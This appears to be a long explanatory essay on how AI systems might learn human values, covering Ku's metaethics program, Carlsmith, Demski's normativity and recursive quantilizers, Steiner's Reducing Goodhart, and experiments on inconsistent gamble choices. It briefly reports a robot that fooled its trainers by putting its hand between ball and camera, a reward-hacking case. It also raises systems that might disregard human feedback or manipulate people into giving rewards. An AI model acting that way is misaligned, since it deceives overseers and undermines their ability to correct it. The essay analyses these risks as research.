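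The system also has to work out what the person's thoughts are about. Ku starts with sensations, which in this theory refer only to their own occurrence. More complicated thoughts combine these logically and causally, as in "whatever is causing this sensation". In a forum comment, Ku explains that an observer should attribute the more complicated thought only when it accounts for the brain's workings and behaviour better than the simple one. A parent who wants their child to be healthy wants the child to actually be healthy, so an AI system that only gave the parent the sensation of seeing a healthy child would have misread the desire.

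### Criteria for what to value

Ku distinguishes two levels within the decision algorithm. A first-order utility function ranks outcomes, and the person uses it to decide what to do. A higher-order utility function contains the person's criteria for deciding what to value or how to decide. A referee who notices that she goes easy on players she likes, and resolves to stop, has made a higher-order decision. In Ku's scheme, her criterion determines which changes to her other values count, so it is not, as Watson might object, just one more desire.

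Ku first tried to extract these criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for that. In the 2019 outline, the AI system instead simulates every possible continuation of the person, meaning every way their mind could develop from now on, and combines the resulting values. The system weights each continuation by how likely it is, how well its decisions about values satisfy the person's higher-order criteria, and what Ku calls agential identity, which is the absence of distortion. A distortion is a change in values that does not come from satisfying the higher-order criteria. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to cause such changes. Without weighting for agential identity, the system might end up serving "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion" of the original person.

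Ku combines the continuations with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many rankings of outcomes into one, as an election does. A social welfare function also combines the results for different people, but first the system replaces each person's concepts with the things they refer to. For example, if one resident wants to save "the old mill" and another wants to demolish "that eyesore by the river", the system has to recognise that they are arguing about the same building.

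Readers found two gaps in this part. One reader asked how the system would choose between a middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst, which a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't settle. Ku agreed and planned to include gambles in people's rankings. The other gap concerns how the system divides the world into outcomes. Suppose someone ranks four outcomes and everyone then agrees that the middle two are the same. Merging them leaves the best outcome two steps above the worst instead of three, which can change the compromise between people. Ku replied that the first version takes the list of outcomes as given.

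### What the code does

Ku wrote the whole construction as a program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory. The main function takes a model of the world and a set of brain models, and would return a utility function for an AI system. Nobody can run it on a person, because nobody has such models or a powerful enough computer. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the only step Ku knows to be strictly uncomputable is finding the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, and an approximation could replace it. A computer could in principle finish the rest, but in a time Ku describes as "super-duper exponentially exponential".

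Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones, and expected any remaining bugs to be fairly minor. These tests can catch programming errors, but they can't show that the program would find anyone's values, because that would require a real brain model and some independent way of knowing what the person valued.

One reader quoted a comment in the code about mapping each brain to "its rational self's values" and wondered how many scientific breakthroughs that would take. Ku invited readers to name any specific function that nobody knows how to compute. The challenge is fair, and the code's precision is an advantage over Armstrong's agenda, which leaves several important terms undefined. But a program can precisely define the wrong thing. Ku calls the code a scaffold and hopes that people who disagree with one part will replace that part and keep the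 rest.

In 2021 Ku presented the same ideas in a less technical talk, and Armstrong was among those who asked questions. In comments on the talk, Ku said that a scaled-down system could estimate values from ordinary data about people but would still need an accurate concept of what it was estimating. Ku's forum page also lists *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, a theoretical framework whose title describes a related task.

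### Dana and the flats

An invented case shows how the weighting would work. Dana used to support building more flats in her town. Two years ago she joined a circle of prominent local people who oppose the flats, and she enjoyed their approval. She now sincerely opposes the flats too. Suppose her brain contains two higher-order criteria: she doesn't want popularity to be her reason for holding a political opinion, and she wants her opinions to take account of everyone affected.

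The table gives four continuations. The numbers are made up, and multiplying them is only the simplest way to combine Ku's three considerations.

| What happens next | Her view of the flats | Likelihood | Fit with her criteria | Agential identity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her circle praises her, and her view hardens | Against | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| She makes new friends and copies their view | For | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
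| She meets people who can't find a home and realises she had ignored them | For | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.12 |
| She studies the plans and finds that the flats would flood the street below | Against | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |

By likelihood alone, Dana would oppose the flats by 65 to 35. With Ku's weights, support gets 0.14 of a total weight of 0.24, or about 58%. Ku would apply a social welfare function to full sets of values rather than count votes on one question, but the effect is similar.

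Dana reaches the same opinion in the second and third continuations, but the third counts six times as much despite being less likely. This is because in the third she changes her mind for a reason her own criteria recognise, while in the second she only exchanges one set of friends for another. The fourth also counts for a lot relative to its likelihood, even though Dana ends up agreeing with the circle. So the system doesn't treat an opinion as false just because she picked it up through status-seeking.

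But Dana's original change of mind happened two years before the simulation starts. Agential identity only penalises distortions after that start, so only her criteria can reverse the earlier one. If Dana had no objection to holding opinions for popularity, the system would have much less reason to correct her. Suppose the circle has also taught her that sensible people defer to those with standing in the community. If she has made that one of her criteria, the first continuation fits it well, and the praise no longer causes a distortion even though it has the same effect on her opinion.

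### One person's bias, another person's taste

In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Gordon Worley, another writer on alignment, asked Ku how anyone could measure how much distortion was happening, or tell whether it was unrelated to the person's values. Ku answered that, by definition, the changes that count come from satisfying the higher-order criteria, and changes from any other cause are distortions.

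Worley was not satisfied. He pointed out that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that a higher-order criterion could itself be a distortion rather than rational. He also thought that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. If the system removed them all, he wondered what would be left apart from a standard of rationality that everyone shared.

Ku said there was little to do but repeat the definition. Noise and bias are examples of what Ku expects it to cover, not part of the definition itself. A criterion that the person ends up rejecting is more like a reason that other reasons have overruled, not a distortion. To judge whether a criterion is rational, people have to use another criterion, unless the first one applies to itself. As for uniqueness, Ku mostly doesn't believe in norms that bind every possible agent. Humans probably share many criteria because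 they evolved together, with subtle differences from their upbringing and surroundings. Two people with the same criterion could still reach different results if it takes account of where each of them starts.

The system first identifies a person's criteria from the structure of the brain and then uses them to define distortion, which avoids the obvious circularity. But this has odd consequences for tastes. Suppose a man loves opera because he once loved a woman who took him to it. He keeps that taste unless it conflicts with one of his criteria. If he would instead acquire it next year in the same way, the system would treat the change as a distortion, unless he has a criterion in favor of picking up tastes from people he loves. Perhaps most people have such a criterion, but few can have thought about it.

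Ku's answer also gets no further than Frankfurt's in resolving the regress. Each criterion is judged by another, and the series can end only with one that applies to itself. A man's criterion "I should believe what my father taught me" passes its own test if his father taught him that too. The system can then stop there, even though passing the test doesn't give the man a reason to trust his father.

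Ku's theory doesn't specify which criteria people have, but Ku suspects that they amount to some version of reflective equilibrium, the agreement between preferences and meta-preferences that Armstrong deliberately did not aim for. The two proposals needn't conflict here, because if Armstrong's brain contains a strong criterion against giving up cherished values for the sake of consistency, Ku's system should follow it when it extrapolates his values.

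### People who want their views frozen

Wei Dai, who had criticised Armstrong for trusting people's meta-preferences, raised a similar problem after Ku's 2021 talk. He thought that a person's deepest norms leave most of their moral opinions open, and that the status games they play settle much of what is left open. He asked how Ku's algorithm would handle the many people in such games who want to freeze their moral opinions against further reflection.

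Ku agreed that people's moral opinions often don't follow from correct reasoning about their fundamental norms. Biases such as status games also shape those opinions. Ku said the theory "carefully avoids the distortions" and follows the paths on which people reason correctly. In Ku's view, what someone consciously wants doesn't matter much unless it meets the standards they implicitly appeal to when they reflect.

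This works well for Dana as she first appeared. If she avoids discussing the flats because she might change her mind and lose her friends, the avoidance fails her own criteria, and the system can ignore it. It works less well for someone who believes that a good person never reopens certain questions, because that belief is itself a criterion for how to decide, and Ku's higher-order utility function contains such criteria. If the system discards the belief because it came from a status game, it is judging the criterion by its origin, which Ku's definition of distortion doesn't allow. If the system keeps the belief, refusing to reflect counts as correct reasoning for this person. Ku could answer that such people usually have other criteria that would overrule this one. That may be true, but it is a guess about human psychology and does not follow from the theory.

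Ku's reply doesn't fully address Wei Dai's other point either. If someone's norms leave a question open, they can reason correctly and still reach any of several answers. The social welfare function would produce a compromise between those answers, but nothing in the person's norms makes that compromise the right one.

Wei Dai also asked how the design compared with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2012 design, which defines an AI system's goal by what a simulated person would conclude. Ku objected that simulating a whole person reproduces all their biases, and that the simulated people might stagnate, go slowly insane in their strange surroundings, or turn into different people. Ku thought it cleaner to understand how a person reasons about values and extrapolate only that. Yet the 2019 outline also simulates continuations of the brain, because Ku had found the criteria too tangled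 to extract. Giving less weight to continuations that go astray is better than trusting a single simulation, but it requires a way to distinguish going astray from growth, which was Worley's question.

Ku argues that a superintelligent system needs to be better at ethics than any human. Even the most virtuous people in history look badly flawed in hindsight, so Ku does not think the solution is to find a trustworthy person and extrapolate their values. In this theory, though, the system can improve on someone's ethics only by using criteria that the person already has. Starting from Huckleberry Finn's values, it might decide not to send Jim back if Huck's brain contains a standard by which his friendship with Jim counts against what he was taught in Missouri. Otherwise, it would still send Jim back, despite reasoning more carefully than Huck does.

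Ku accepts that the theory could be wrong and would like it to be self-correcting, so that an adequate first version would eventually become the correct one. Ku would also have the system show its work, and would check that work alongside the system's solutions to unrelated philosophical problems. These precautions are sensible, but somebody still has to judge whether the first version is adequate.

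### How much charity assumes

All of this depends on having found the right criteria, and charity helps to choose them. We need it to rule out the anti-rational planner, which the causal match can't do because an observer could label the same brain process "how much they want it" or "how much they hate it". Charity is therefore a normative assumption, though assuming that people mostly make sense is milder than most such assumptions.

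But too much charity would explain away mistakes. Dana's last two years have at least two interpretations. One is that she cares about housing, and her wish for approval has biased her judgement. The other is that she cares about approval, and sensibly adopted the opinion that earned it. The second interpretation is more charitable because it attributes no mistake to Dana. It may also be shorter, and it satisfies the condition of ambition by explaining the effect of the praise as part of a decision.

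Dana's criterion against popular opinions should protect her from this interpretation, but it may not, because Ku also wants the algorithm to be instrumentally rational in its higher-order utility functions, so that people's decisions about what to value serve their criteria. Dana changed her values to please the circle. Under the interpretation that makes this change most rational, she has a criterion in favour of pleasing people, and her remarks about independent thinking are another way of pleasing them.

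The causal match limits how far this can go. If Dana's brain has a process that checks her opinions for signs of flattery and sometimes makes her drop one, a translation that leaves it out will fail to match her brain in some situation. But how much weight the process deserves depends on how the designer balances charity against compression and the other conditions. Different balances could give Dana different criteria, and so different distortions. Charity biases the system against finding mistakes, even though it doesn't assume the whole answer, and this is a serious weakness in a method for separating mistakes from values. Charlie Steiner proposes instead that the AI system model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

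### Whose idealised self?

Even if the system found Dana's criteria and extrapolated them perfectly, she might ask why the result should bind her. Proposals like Ku's rest on the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. This view was once something like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about ethics, but he came to doubt that any one idealisation has automatic authority.

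Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and complete information. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. It regards the alternative, a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, as a ridiculous mistake. The being may have discovered something precious, or it may have gone wrong. Carlsmith would agree with it if he became it, but that doesn't show it is right, since he would also agree with the results of a good brainwashing.

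If the brain stored a person's values in one place, we could easily make the person smarter and check that the stored values stayed the same. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such store, only a jumble of beliefs, habits and desires. Ku is more hopeful, since the decision algorithm is an attempt to find one at the level of the criteria. But Ku resorted to simulating continuations because the brain was too messy to read the criteria from directly, which suggests that their views are not so far apart.

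Without such an entry, somebody has to choose how to idealise the person. Carlsmith doesn't think the facts alone can settle that choice. Complete information doesn't determine how people should resolve a conflict between two things they want as ends in themselves, and they might end up with different values if they learned the same facts in a different order.

Ku relies on the standards a person already has. Carlsmith points out that people can be as torn about how to reflect as about everything else. Like Watson, he doubts that a wish to be rid of a desire, such as a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail, automatically takes priority over the desire itself. And if a person's present standards decide everything, the person can't be mistaken about them, yet in practice people do question their standards. Someone whose method of reflection implies that they should stop caring about their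 friends may well conclude that the method is wrong. Ku allows for some of this, since one criterion can overrule another, but under the theory an objection from outside the criteria doesn't count.

Letting the idealised self choose the method doesn't help. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it had led them to care about paperclips. Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter either, since Carlsmith can always imagine another group of copies of himself to check the last one.

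He does see some value in agreement between different idealisations. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Ku's combination of continuations could give similar reassurance. If almost every continuation of Dana rejected flats that would flood the street below, she would have good reason to reject them now. A split of 58 to 42 on flats in general is much weaker evidence, especially when a slightly different weighting could reverse it.

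Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person can choose to ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow it. A person can reasonably live this way, but it doesn't give an AI system the finished utility function to maximise that Ku set out to define. The system could still tell Dana about the continuation in which she meets people who can't find a home. She could then go and meet them herself, and what they told her might change her mind about the flats.

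## Feedback at every level, with no final judge

Armstrong and Ku looked for a place where the judging of judgements could stop. Other proposals let the judging go on for ever and try to make that harmless. An endless series can still have a definite result. For example, the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 1.

### Taking the limit

A reader of Armstrong's 2018 post suggested sorting preferences into levels. Level 0 preferences would concern ordinary rewards, such as bacon, and preferences at each higher level could only approve or disapprove of those one level below. This prevents loops, so any fixed number of levels gives every preference one definite weight. The reader proposed adding more and more levels and using the value that each preference's weight approaches.

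An equivalent method is to adjust all the weights at once, each by what the other preferences think of it, and then repeat. Take two preferences of weight 5, each with an endorsement of −0.5 for the other. They always have the same weight as each other, so if that weight is x, the next round gives

max(0, 5 − 0.5x)

The weight falls from 5 to 2.5, rises to 3.75, and keeps alternating, with each change half the size of the last. Levels after the first few therefore change it very little, and it settles at 10/3, the solution of x = 5 − 0.5x.

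If each preference completely disapproves of the other, both weights fall to 0 in the first round. A preference with no weight can't lower the other's weight, so both weights return to 5 in the second round and alternate between (5, 5) and (0, 0) forever.

| Round | Half disapproval, weights 5 and 5 | Full disapproval, weights 5 and 5 | Full disapproval, weights 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
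| 1 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 3.75, 3.75 | 5, 5 | 6, 2 |
| 3 | 3.13, 3.13 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 4 | 3.44, 3.44 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
| In the end | 10/3, 10/3 | Never settles | 6, 0 |

In the second case, the answer depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even, and nothing about the person determines that. The reader thought the failure to settle might be a good way to represent a contradiction. It could prompt a system to ask the person more questions, but it doesn't determine what the system should do in the meantime. A designer could use the midpoint, 2.5, which Armstrong's averaging over orders also gives, but then the regress ends only because the designer chose to end it.

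The last column shows the smoker whose morning and evening judgements reject each other. The calculation settles, but the evening's guilt ends up with no weight. The same would happen after a hundred rounds if the weights were 5.1 and 5. Nobody can measure feelings that precisely, so this is a poor way to decide between the two judgements. The designer also has to choose the formula and assume that the smoker's disapproval continues unchanged at levels the smoker has never thought about.

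A similar calculation can combine a group's judgements. The FAR.AI talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes asking people which values are wiser than others in a particular situation. Their answers form a "moral graph", with an arrow towards the wiser value wherever people broadly agree. The speaker suggests analysing the graph with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, in which a page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. This is circular, but the scores settle because each page passes on only part of its score, so the effect of the loop shrinks with every round, as it does with half disapproval. The settled result can still be unwise, since in Huckleberry Finn's Missouri the arrows would probably have pointed towards returning Jim to his owner.

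### Learning without a gold standard

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted the system to learn the rules for judging as well. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) starts from how children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes and usually learn to speak correctly anyway. Nobody can give them all the rules of grammar, because linguists are still trying to work them out. Adults can usually tell a good sentence from a bad one, but not always. So common usage, stated rules and corrections are all evidence of what is correct, but none of them defines it. Demski thinks "should" works like this in general, and he calls what it refers to "normativity".

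One weakness of the comparison is that language has no single correct usage, as Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman point out in a 2021 review of the agenda. A news report and a novel follow different norms, and a system could write both better than any human without getting closer to a single ideal. The same may be true of a person's values, so the learning could have several good end points.

Demski's first requirement is that the system never completely trust any piece of feedback. Suppose the smoker says at night that they shouldn't have bought the packet. The next day they tell the system to ignore whatever they say when they're tired. A week later they admit they gave that instruction only because they wanted a cigarette. Demski would have the system treat each statement as evidence about smoking and about how to interpret the other two, and let it revise its interpretation of any of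 them.

One existing tool, the Jeffrey update, lets a trainer label a picture as 90% likely to be a cat, and later evidence can still overturn the label. But the trainer has to get the 90% right. Demski prefers "virtual evidence", where the trainer gives only the strength of the evidence. If the smoker's regret counts as three-to-one evidence that buying was a mistake, a system that began at even odds would become 75% confident that it was, and one that began more sceptical would end up lower.

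That handles weak feedback, but Demski also wants the system to learn what feedback means. It might learn that a trainer's judgements get worse just before lunch, that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean it is bad, or that "I don't understand" can mean "I don't approve". This brings back the regress, because the system needs some way to tell whether it has interpreted people correctly.

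Demski describes how designers who can't write down human values usually try to have a system learn them, but then have to specify how it should learn. If they have it learn that too, they have to specify how it learns to learn. Each step helps a little but leaves a new problem one level up. So he proposes that the system learn at every level and apply lessons from one level to the others. For example, if people correct it for manipulating them into saying they like something, it should also avoid manipulating them into saying how their likes ought to count.

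This sharing is essential because people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels, as Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. Without sharing, the higher levels would stay very uncertain, and a system that hasn't learned how to learn can't learn much at the lower levels either.

He also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached an answer. In one well-known experiment, people trained a robot to pick up a ball by judging its attempts, and it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The trainers rewarded this because they were judging only what they saw. They might have caught the trick if they had been giving feedback on the robot's reasoning, provided that they could see and understand it.

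### A level that judges itself

If one part of the system handles criticism of the rest, people also need a way to criticise that part. Demski's *Normativity* (2020) explains the alternative with two kinds of infinity. In the ordinal numbers, which describe positions in a sequence, the first infinite number is ω, and ω + 1 comes after it. A judge at level ω would therefore need another judge above it. In the cardinal numbers, which describe sizes, adding one to the smallest infinity changes nothing:

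ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀

Demski wants a level, analogous to ℵ₀, that oversees itself as well as every level below it. This would answer Watson's complaint about higher-order desires, because no level would have automatic authority. But the analogy only describes the goal and doesn't explain how to reach it.

A reader objected that any such system still needs a formal framework, and that the framework can't revise itself. If the system could revise anything, only physics would limit where it ended up. Demski replied by comparing the system to a programmable computer, whose hardware is fixed but can run a huge range of programs. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the framework assumes as much as any other, but it also means that the designer still supplies the fixed framework.

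Another reader proposed that a system start by assuming a person is trying to communicate something. In the word game Codenames, a player given the clue "blue" may guess "sky" and "sapphire" rather than "sky" and "water", because "weather" would have been a better clue for the second pair. A system could treat all its training data as clues to what people value. It could even treat its own source code as a message from a programmer who may have made a mistake. Demski liked the idea but worried that the system would be stuck with whatever theory of communication it started with. The reader largely agreed and said there was essentially no theory of how a system could get beyond that starting point.

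### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's formal attempt uses quantilizers, which are systems that optimise only mildly. Instead of taking the option with the highest score, a quantilizer picks at random from the best few. It draws its options from a "safe distribution", a source of options that are often mediocre but rarely disastrous. If the probability of disaster in that distribution is c, and the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, then

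risk of disaster ≤ c/q

Restricting the choice to the best tenth makes disaster at most ten times as likely, even if every disastrous option ranks near the top. A risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes at most 1 in 1,000.

In the first version, an untrustworthy initial system could choose successors that looked harmless but were dangerous. It could then disappear from later rounds, where feedback against it would have no effect. The system also could not reinterpret feedback it had already received. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski published a few weeks later, tries to fix both problems.

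In the new version, the quantilizer selects question-answering systems. Each can answer ordinary questions, propose a scoring rule for other such systems, and propose a safe distribution of them. People supply the first scoring rule and the first safe distribution, which the quantilizer uses to produce a set of better systems. It then draws two of them at random, takes a scoring rule from one and a safe distribution from the other, and selects again. It repeats this until another round makes no difference. No system scores itself, because the scoring rule always comes from a separate branch.

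Direct human feedback controls the first round, where the system takes it literally, so people can always rule out behaviour they object to. In later rounds, the system can interpret the same feedback more intelligently. In the smoker's case, it might take "ignore what I say at night" literally in the first round and recognise it as an excuse in a later one. Demski hopes this will let a system reinterpret what people say without ever ignoring them.

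Demski reports serious difficulties, however. The limit on risk applies to only one round of a process that has many. If each round picked from the top tenth and nothing else reduced the danger, the limit would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, then 1 in 10, and after the fourth round it would guarantee nothing. He suggests requiring each round to carry, for example, at most half the risk of the one before, so that the total could never exceed twice the risk of the first round. But the systems themselves would have to estimate that risk, and a single bad estimate could ruin every round after it.

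Random selection can also pick a bad scoring rule, which leads to worse systems that then propose worse rules. Demski expects good starting points to lead to good results, as a ball placed anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom. But he thinks there are many other basins, each with values that are equally consistent and quite different from ours. A system in the wrong basin would pass all its own checks, so people have to start the process in the right one. The designer's first safe distribution therefore has to get right much of what the later rounds were supposed to correct.

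In practice people would give feedback gradually. A partly trained system may also, dangerously, assign such a high probability to people being mistaken about something important that it disregards their later feedback. Demski would avoid running many rounds on too little feedback, but he admits it's hard to know how many are too many. By the end of the post, he suspects that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

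*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes a more general problem. If hypotheses can judge one another, a system's trust in a hypothesis may depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis, a loop like those in Armstrong's model. New evidence against one hypothesis also changes the standing of every hypothesis the first one had judged. Demski says it is unclear how the updating should work. In their review, Jérémy and colleagues add that a level which accepts feedback about itself would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and that different systems might not reach the same conclusions.

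A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter asked Demski why a system needs to handle feedback at levels where it will never get any. The reviewer's point was that if people can't say anything useful at level six, five levels might be enough. Demski answered that the system should work out what people would say with better working memory, to the extent that they think better memory would improve their judgement. The reviewer preferred a system that falls back on safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations, with people expanding the list of familiar ones over time. That seems easier to build, but it relies on people noticing when the system's interpretation is wrong, and a smoker who makes excuses may not notice.

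*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) compares Demski's scheme with two others that don't rely on a correct set of values. It ranks Demski's as the most promising place to start, though hard to implement, and describes plans for a small experiment. More recent work has mostly developed the theory. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend standard decision theory, which allows for uncertainty about facts but assumes that a person's values are fixed. Their extension could help explain why someone should want to keep learning what they value, but people would still need a way to tell learning from being led astray.

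Demski continued the project in a series of posts, *Pointing at Normativity*, and has since put more emphasis on letting trainers correct any part of a system, including its internal hypotheses. A system that learns only from rewards can't rule out the hypothesis that people value whatever makes them give rewards, because that hypothesis fits the data perfectly, even though it would favour manipulating them. Trainers could reject that hypothesis directly. Demski considers this ability necessary but not enough, since trainers still have to recognise the bad hypotheses.

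### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Demski leaves open what the learning should aim at. Charlie Steiner, who had criticised Armstrong's agenda for doing too much by hand, denies that there is a hidden set of true preferences to find. In his series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*, he argues that people are physical systems and that preferences belong to the models we use to understand them. One observer can say that a reluctant addict wants heroin and another that he doesn't, without disagreeing about his behaviour or his brain.

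The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard to maximise it. A system that learned someone's values almost perfectly might still find strange situations in which the small error mattered enormously. If the person has true values that nobody can see, then nobody can measure the error. Steiner instead compares different models of the person with one another. A world that is extremely good according to one model is often terrible according to others, and a system can check for that.

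He illustrates this with ten models of what someone likes to eat. Nine of them rate an unusual meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a system that averaged the models would serve the meal. Averaging makes sense if one model is true and nobody knows which. Steiner thinks none of them is true, so he would give more weight to the pessimistic models or penalise disagreement among the models. A reader replied that the future will often be unfamiliar, especially if AI systems invent new technologies, and then there may be no option on which the models agree.

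This caution also doesn't settle the smoker's case. The situation is very familiar, but any choice about the next packet will score badly either on the model in which the smoker values smoking or on the one in which they want to quit.

Steiner would let the smoker's meta-preferences help decide which model to use. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but he thinks of dancing as a way to spend an evening and of sugar as a sensation lasting a few seconds. A system that modelled him only in terms of brief sensations might conclude that he should stay at home and eat sugar for ever. He doesn't want the most detailed model either, because a sufficiently detailed one would imply that whatever he did was what he wanted, or that he wanted to obey the laws of physics.

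A system needs some model of a person before it can learn how they want to be modelled. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner accepts this circularity and says that people can want an AI system to reason about them in a particular way "with no deep justification needed". He still thinks the starting point matters. For instance, designers have to tell the system to learn from humans rather than from the evolutionary process that produced them. They also need a rule for turning "don't think of me like that" into a change in the model. Steiner lists that rule as unsolved, along with how to compare preferences that come from different models.

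People may also want others to model them in a flattering way. A bully might prefer to be seen as a man with high standards, and a smoker who is tired of feeling guilty might want the system to treat every packet as a free choice. Steiner gives such stories weight only if the facts support them. That would count against the bully's story if his standards rose whenever he lost his temper. It helps less with the smoker, because the facts fit his description as well as the one he wants to avoid. Steiner's proposal depends here on what people say about themselves, although he had warned Armstrong that people often say disastrous things about how to reason.

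## Experiments that ask people to review their own inconsistent choices

Steiner and Armstrong disagree about how far to trust people's opinions on how to reason, but neither ran an experiment on the question. Economists and psychologists have run relevant experiments since the 1960s. They get people to break a rule of rational choice, show them the inconsistency, and ask whether they want to change anything. Most of these experiments use gambles, because the rules for choosing between gambles are precise and researchers know which questions lead people to break them.

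### An argument that convinced Savage

The best-known questions come from a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. People choose between Gambles 1 and 2 and, separately, between Gambles 3 and 4. The prizes are easiest to compare if each gamble is treated as a lottery with 100 tickets.

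| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. According to the independence axiom, a standard rule of rational choice, the shared tickets should make no difference, so anyone who takes Gamble 1 should also take Gamble 3. If u(x) is the value of receiving x dollars, both choices depend on whether

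0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0)

and the answer can't be yes for one choice and no for the other.

Savage first chose Gambles 1 and 4. After thinking about the tickets, he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote, "I have corrected an error." He clearly judged his own choice to be a mistake, although he had built his theory on the rule it broke.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried the argument on people with less at stake. They asked 29 people to make choices of this kind with imaginary money. Each person then read an argument for the choices they had not made, and chose again. Few changed their minds, and the most common pattern was still to break the axiom.

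Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as a sign that people don't simply do what an experimenter seems to want. That is reasonable, since people who were eager to please should often switch after hearing an expert's argument. But 29 is a small number, and a person may stick to their choice because they didn't follow the argument.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for and against the axiom before they chose. Most then followed the axiom in the Allais problem, but they rated the argument against it as more convincing. If a choice is a mistake when it conflicts with the argument a person endorses, these people made a mistake by following the axiom.

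*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several similar experiments and finds mixed results. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the rules with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices agreed with the rules either before or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he might have steered the executives. In 1974, Herbert Moskowitz gave people written arguments for and against the independence axiom and found a small shift towards it. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate 20 rules. People usually preferred the ones economists consider irrational, and then often made choices that contradicted their own ratings.

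### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck suspected people might give in to an expert's argument out of embarrassment, so they asked people to choose their own rules before making any choices that could break them. They defined a mistake as a violation the person would not keep after understanding both the rule and their own choices.

Their main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each saw diagrams of rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let the experimenters apply it for them or make the choice themselves, and this decision could affect their payment. On average, about 85% chose to have each of six standard rules applied for them.

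They then answered 33 questions about gambles that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. People who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict on a screen. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a third gamble, but then choose the 40% chance of $6 when the third gamble was removed. This breaks the rule that removing an option you didn't pick should not change your choice. Armstrong's diner broke the same rule with the pies. The person could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

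| Rule | Conflicts | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the same question the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an option you didn't pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If two gambles share a part, ignore what that part is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
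| Ignore a third gamble mixed equally into both options (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the gambles, or changed the gambles in a way that still broke the rule.

People usually corrected themselves when they had broken one of the first three rules. They did so less often with the last three, all of which involve mixing gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people wanted exceptions to those last three rules or just found the explanations hard to follow. They also warn against comparing the rules too closely, because the questions differed.

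The results for the last rule suggest that confusion played a large part. It was the most popular of the six, selected by 90% of people, and it is hard to believe that those who broke it wanted worse odds. Yet they left the conflict in place about half the time. Tiredness probably contributed too. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Leaving a contradiction alone therefore does not necessarily mean endorsing it, which also weakens the case that Slovic and Tversky's participants had considered the axiom and rejected it.

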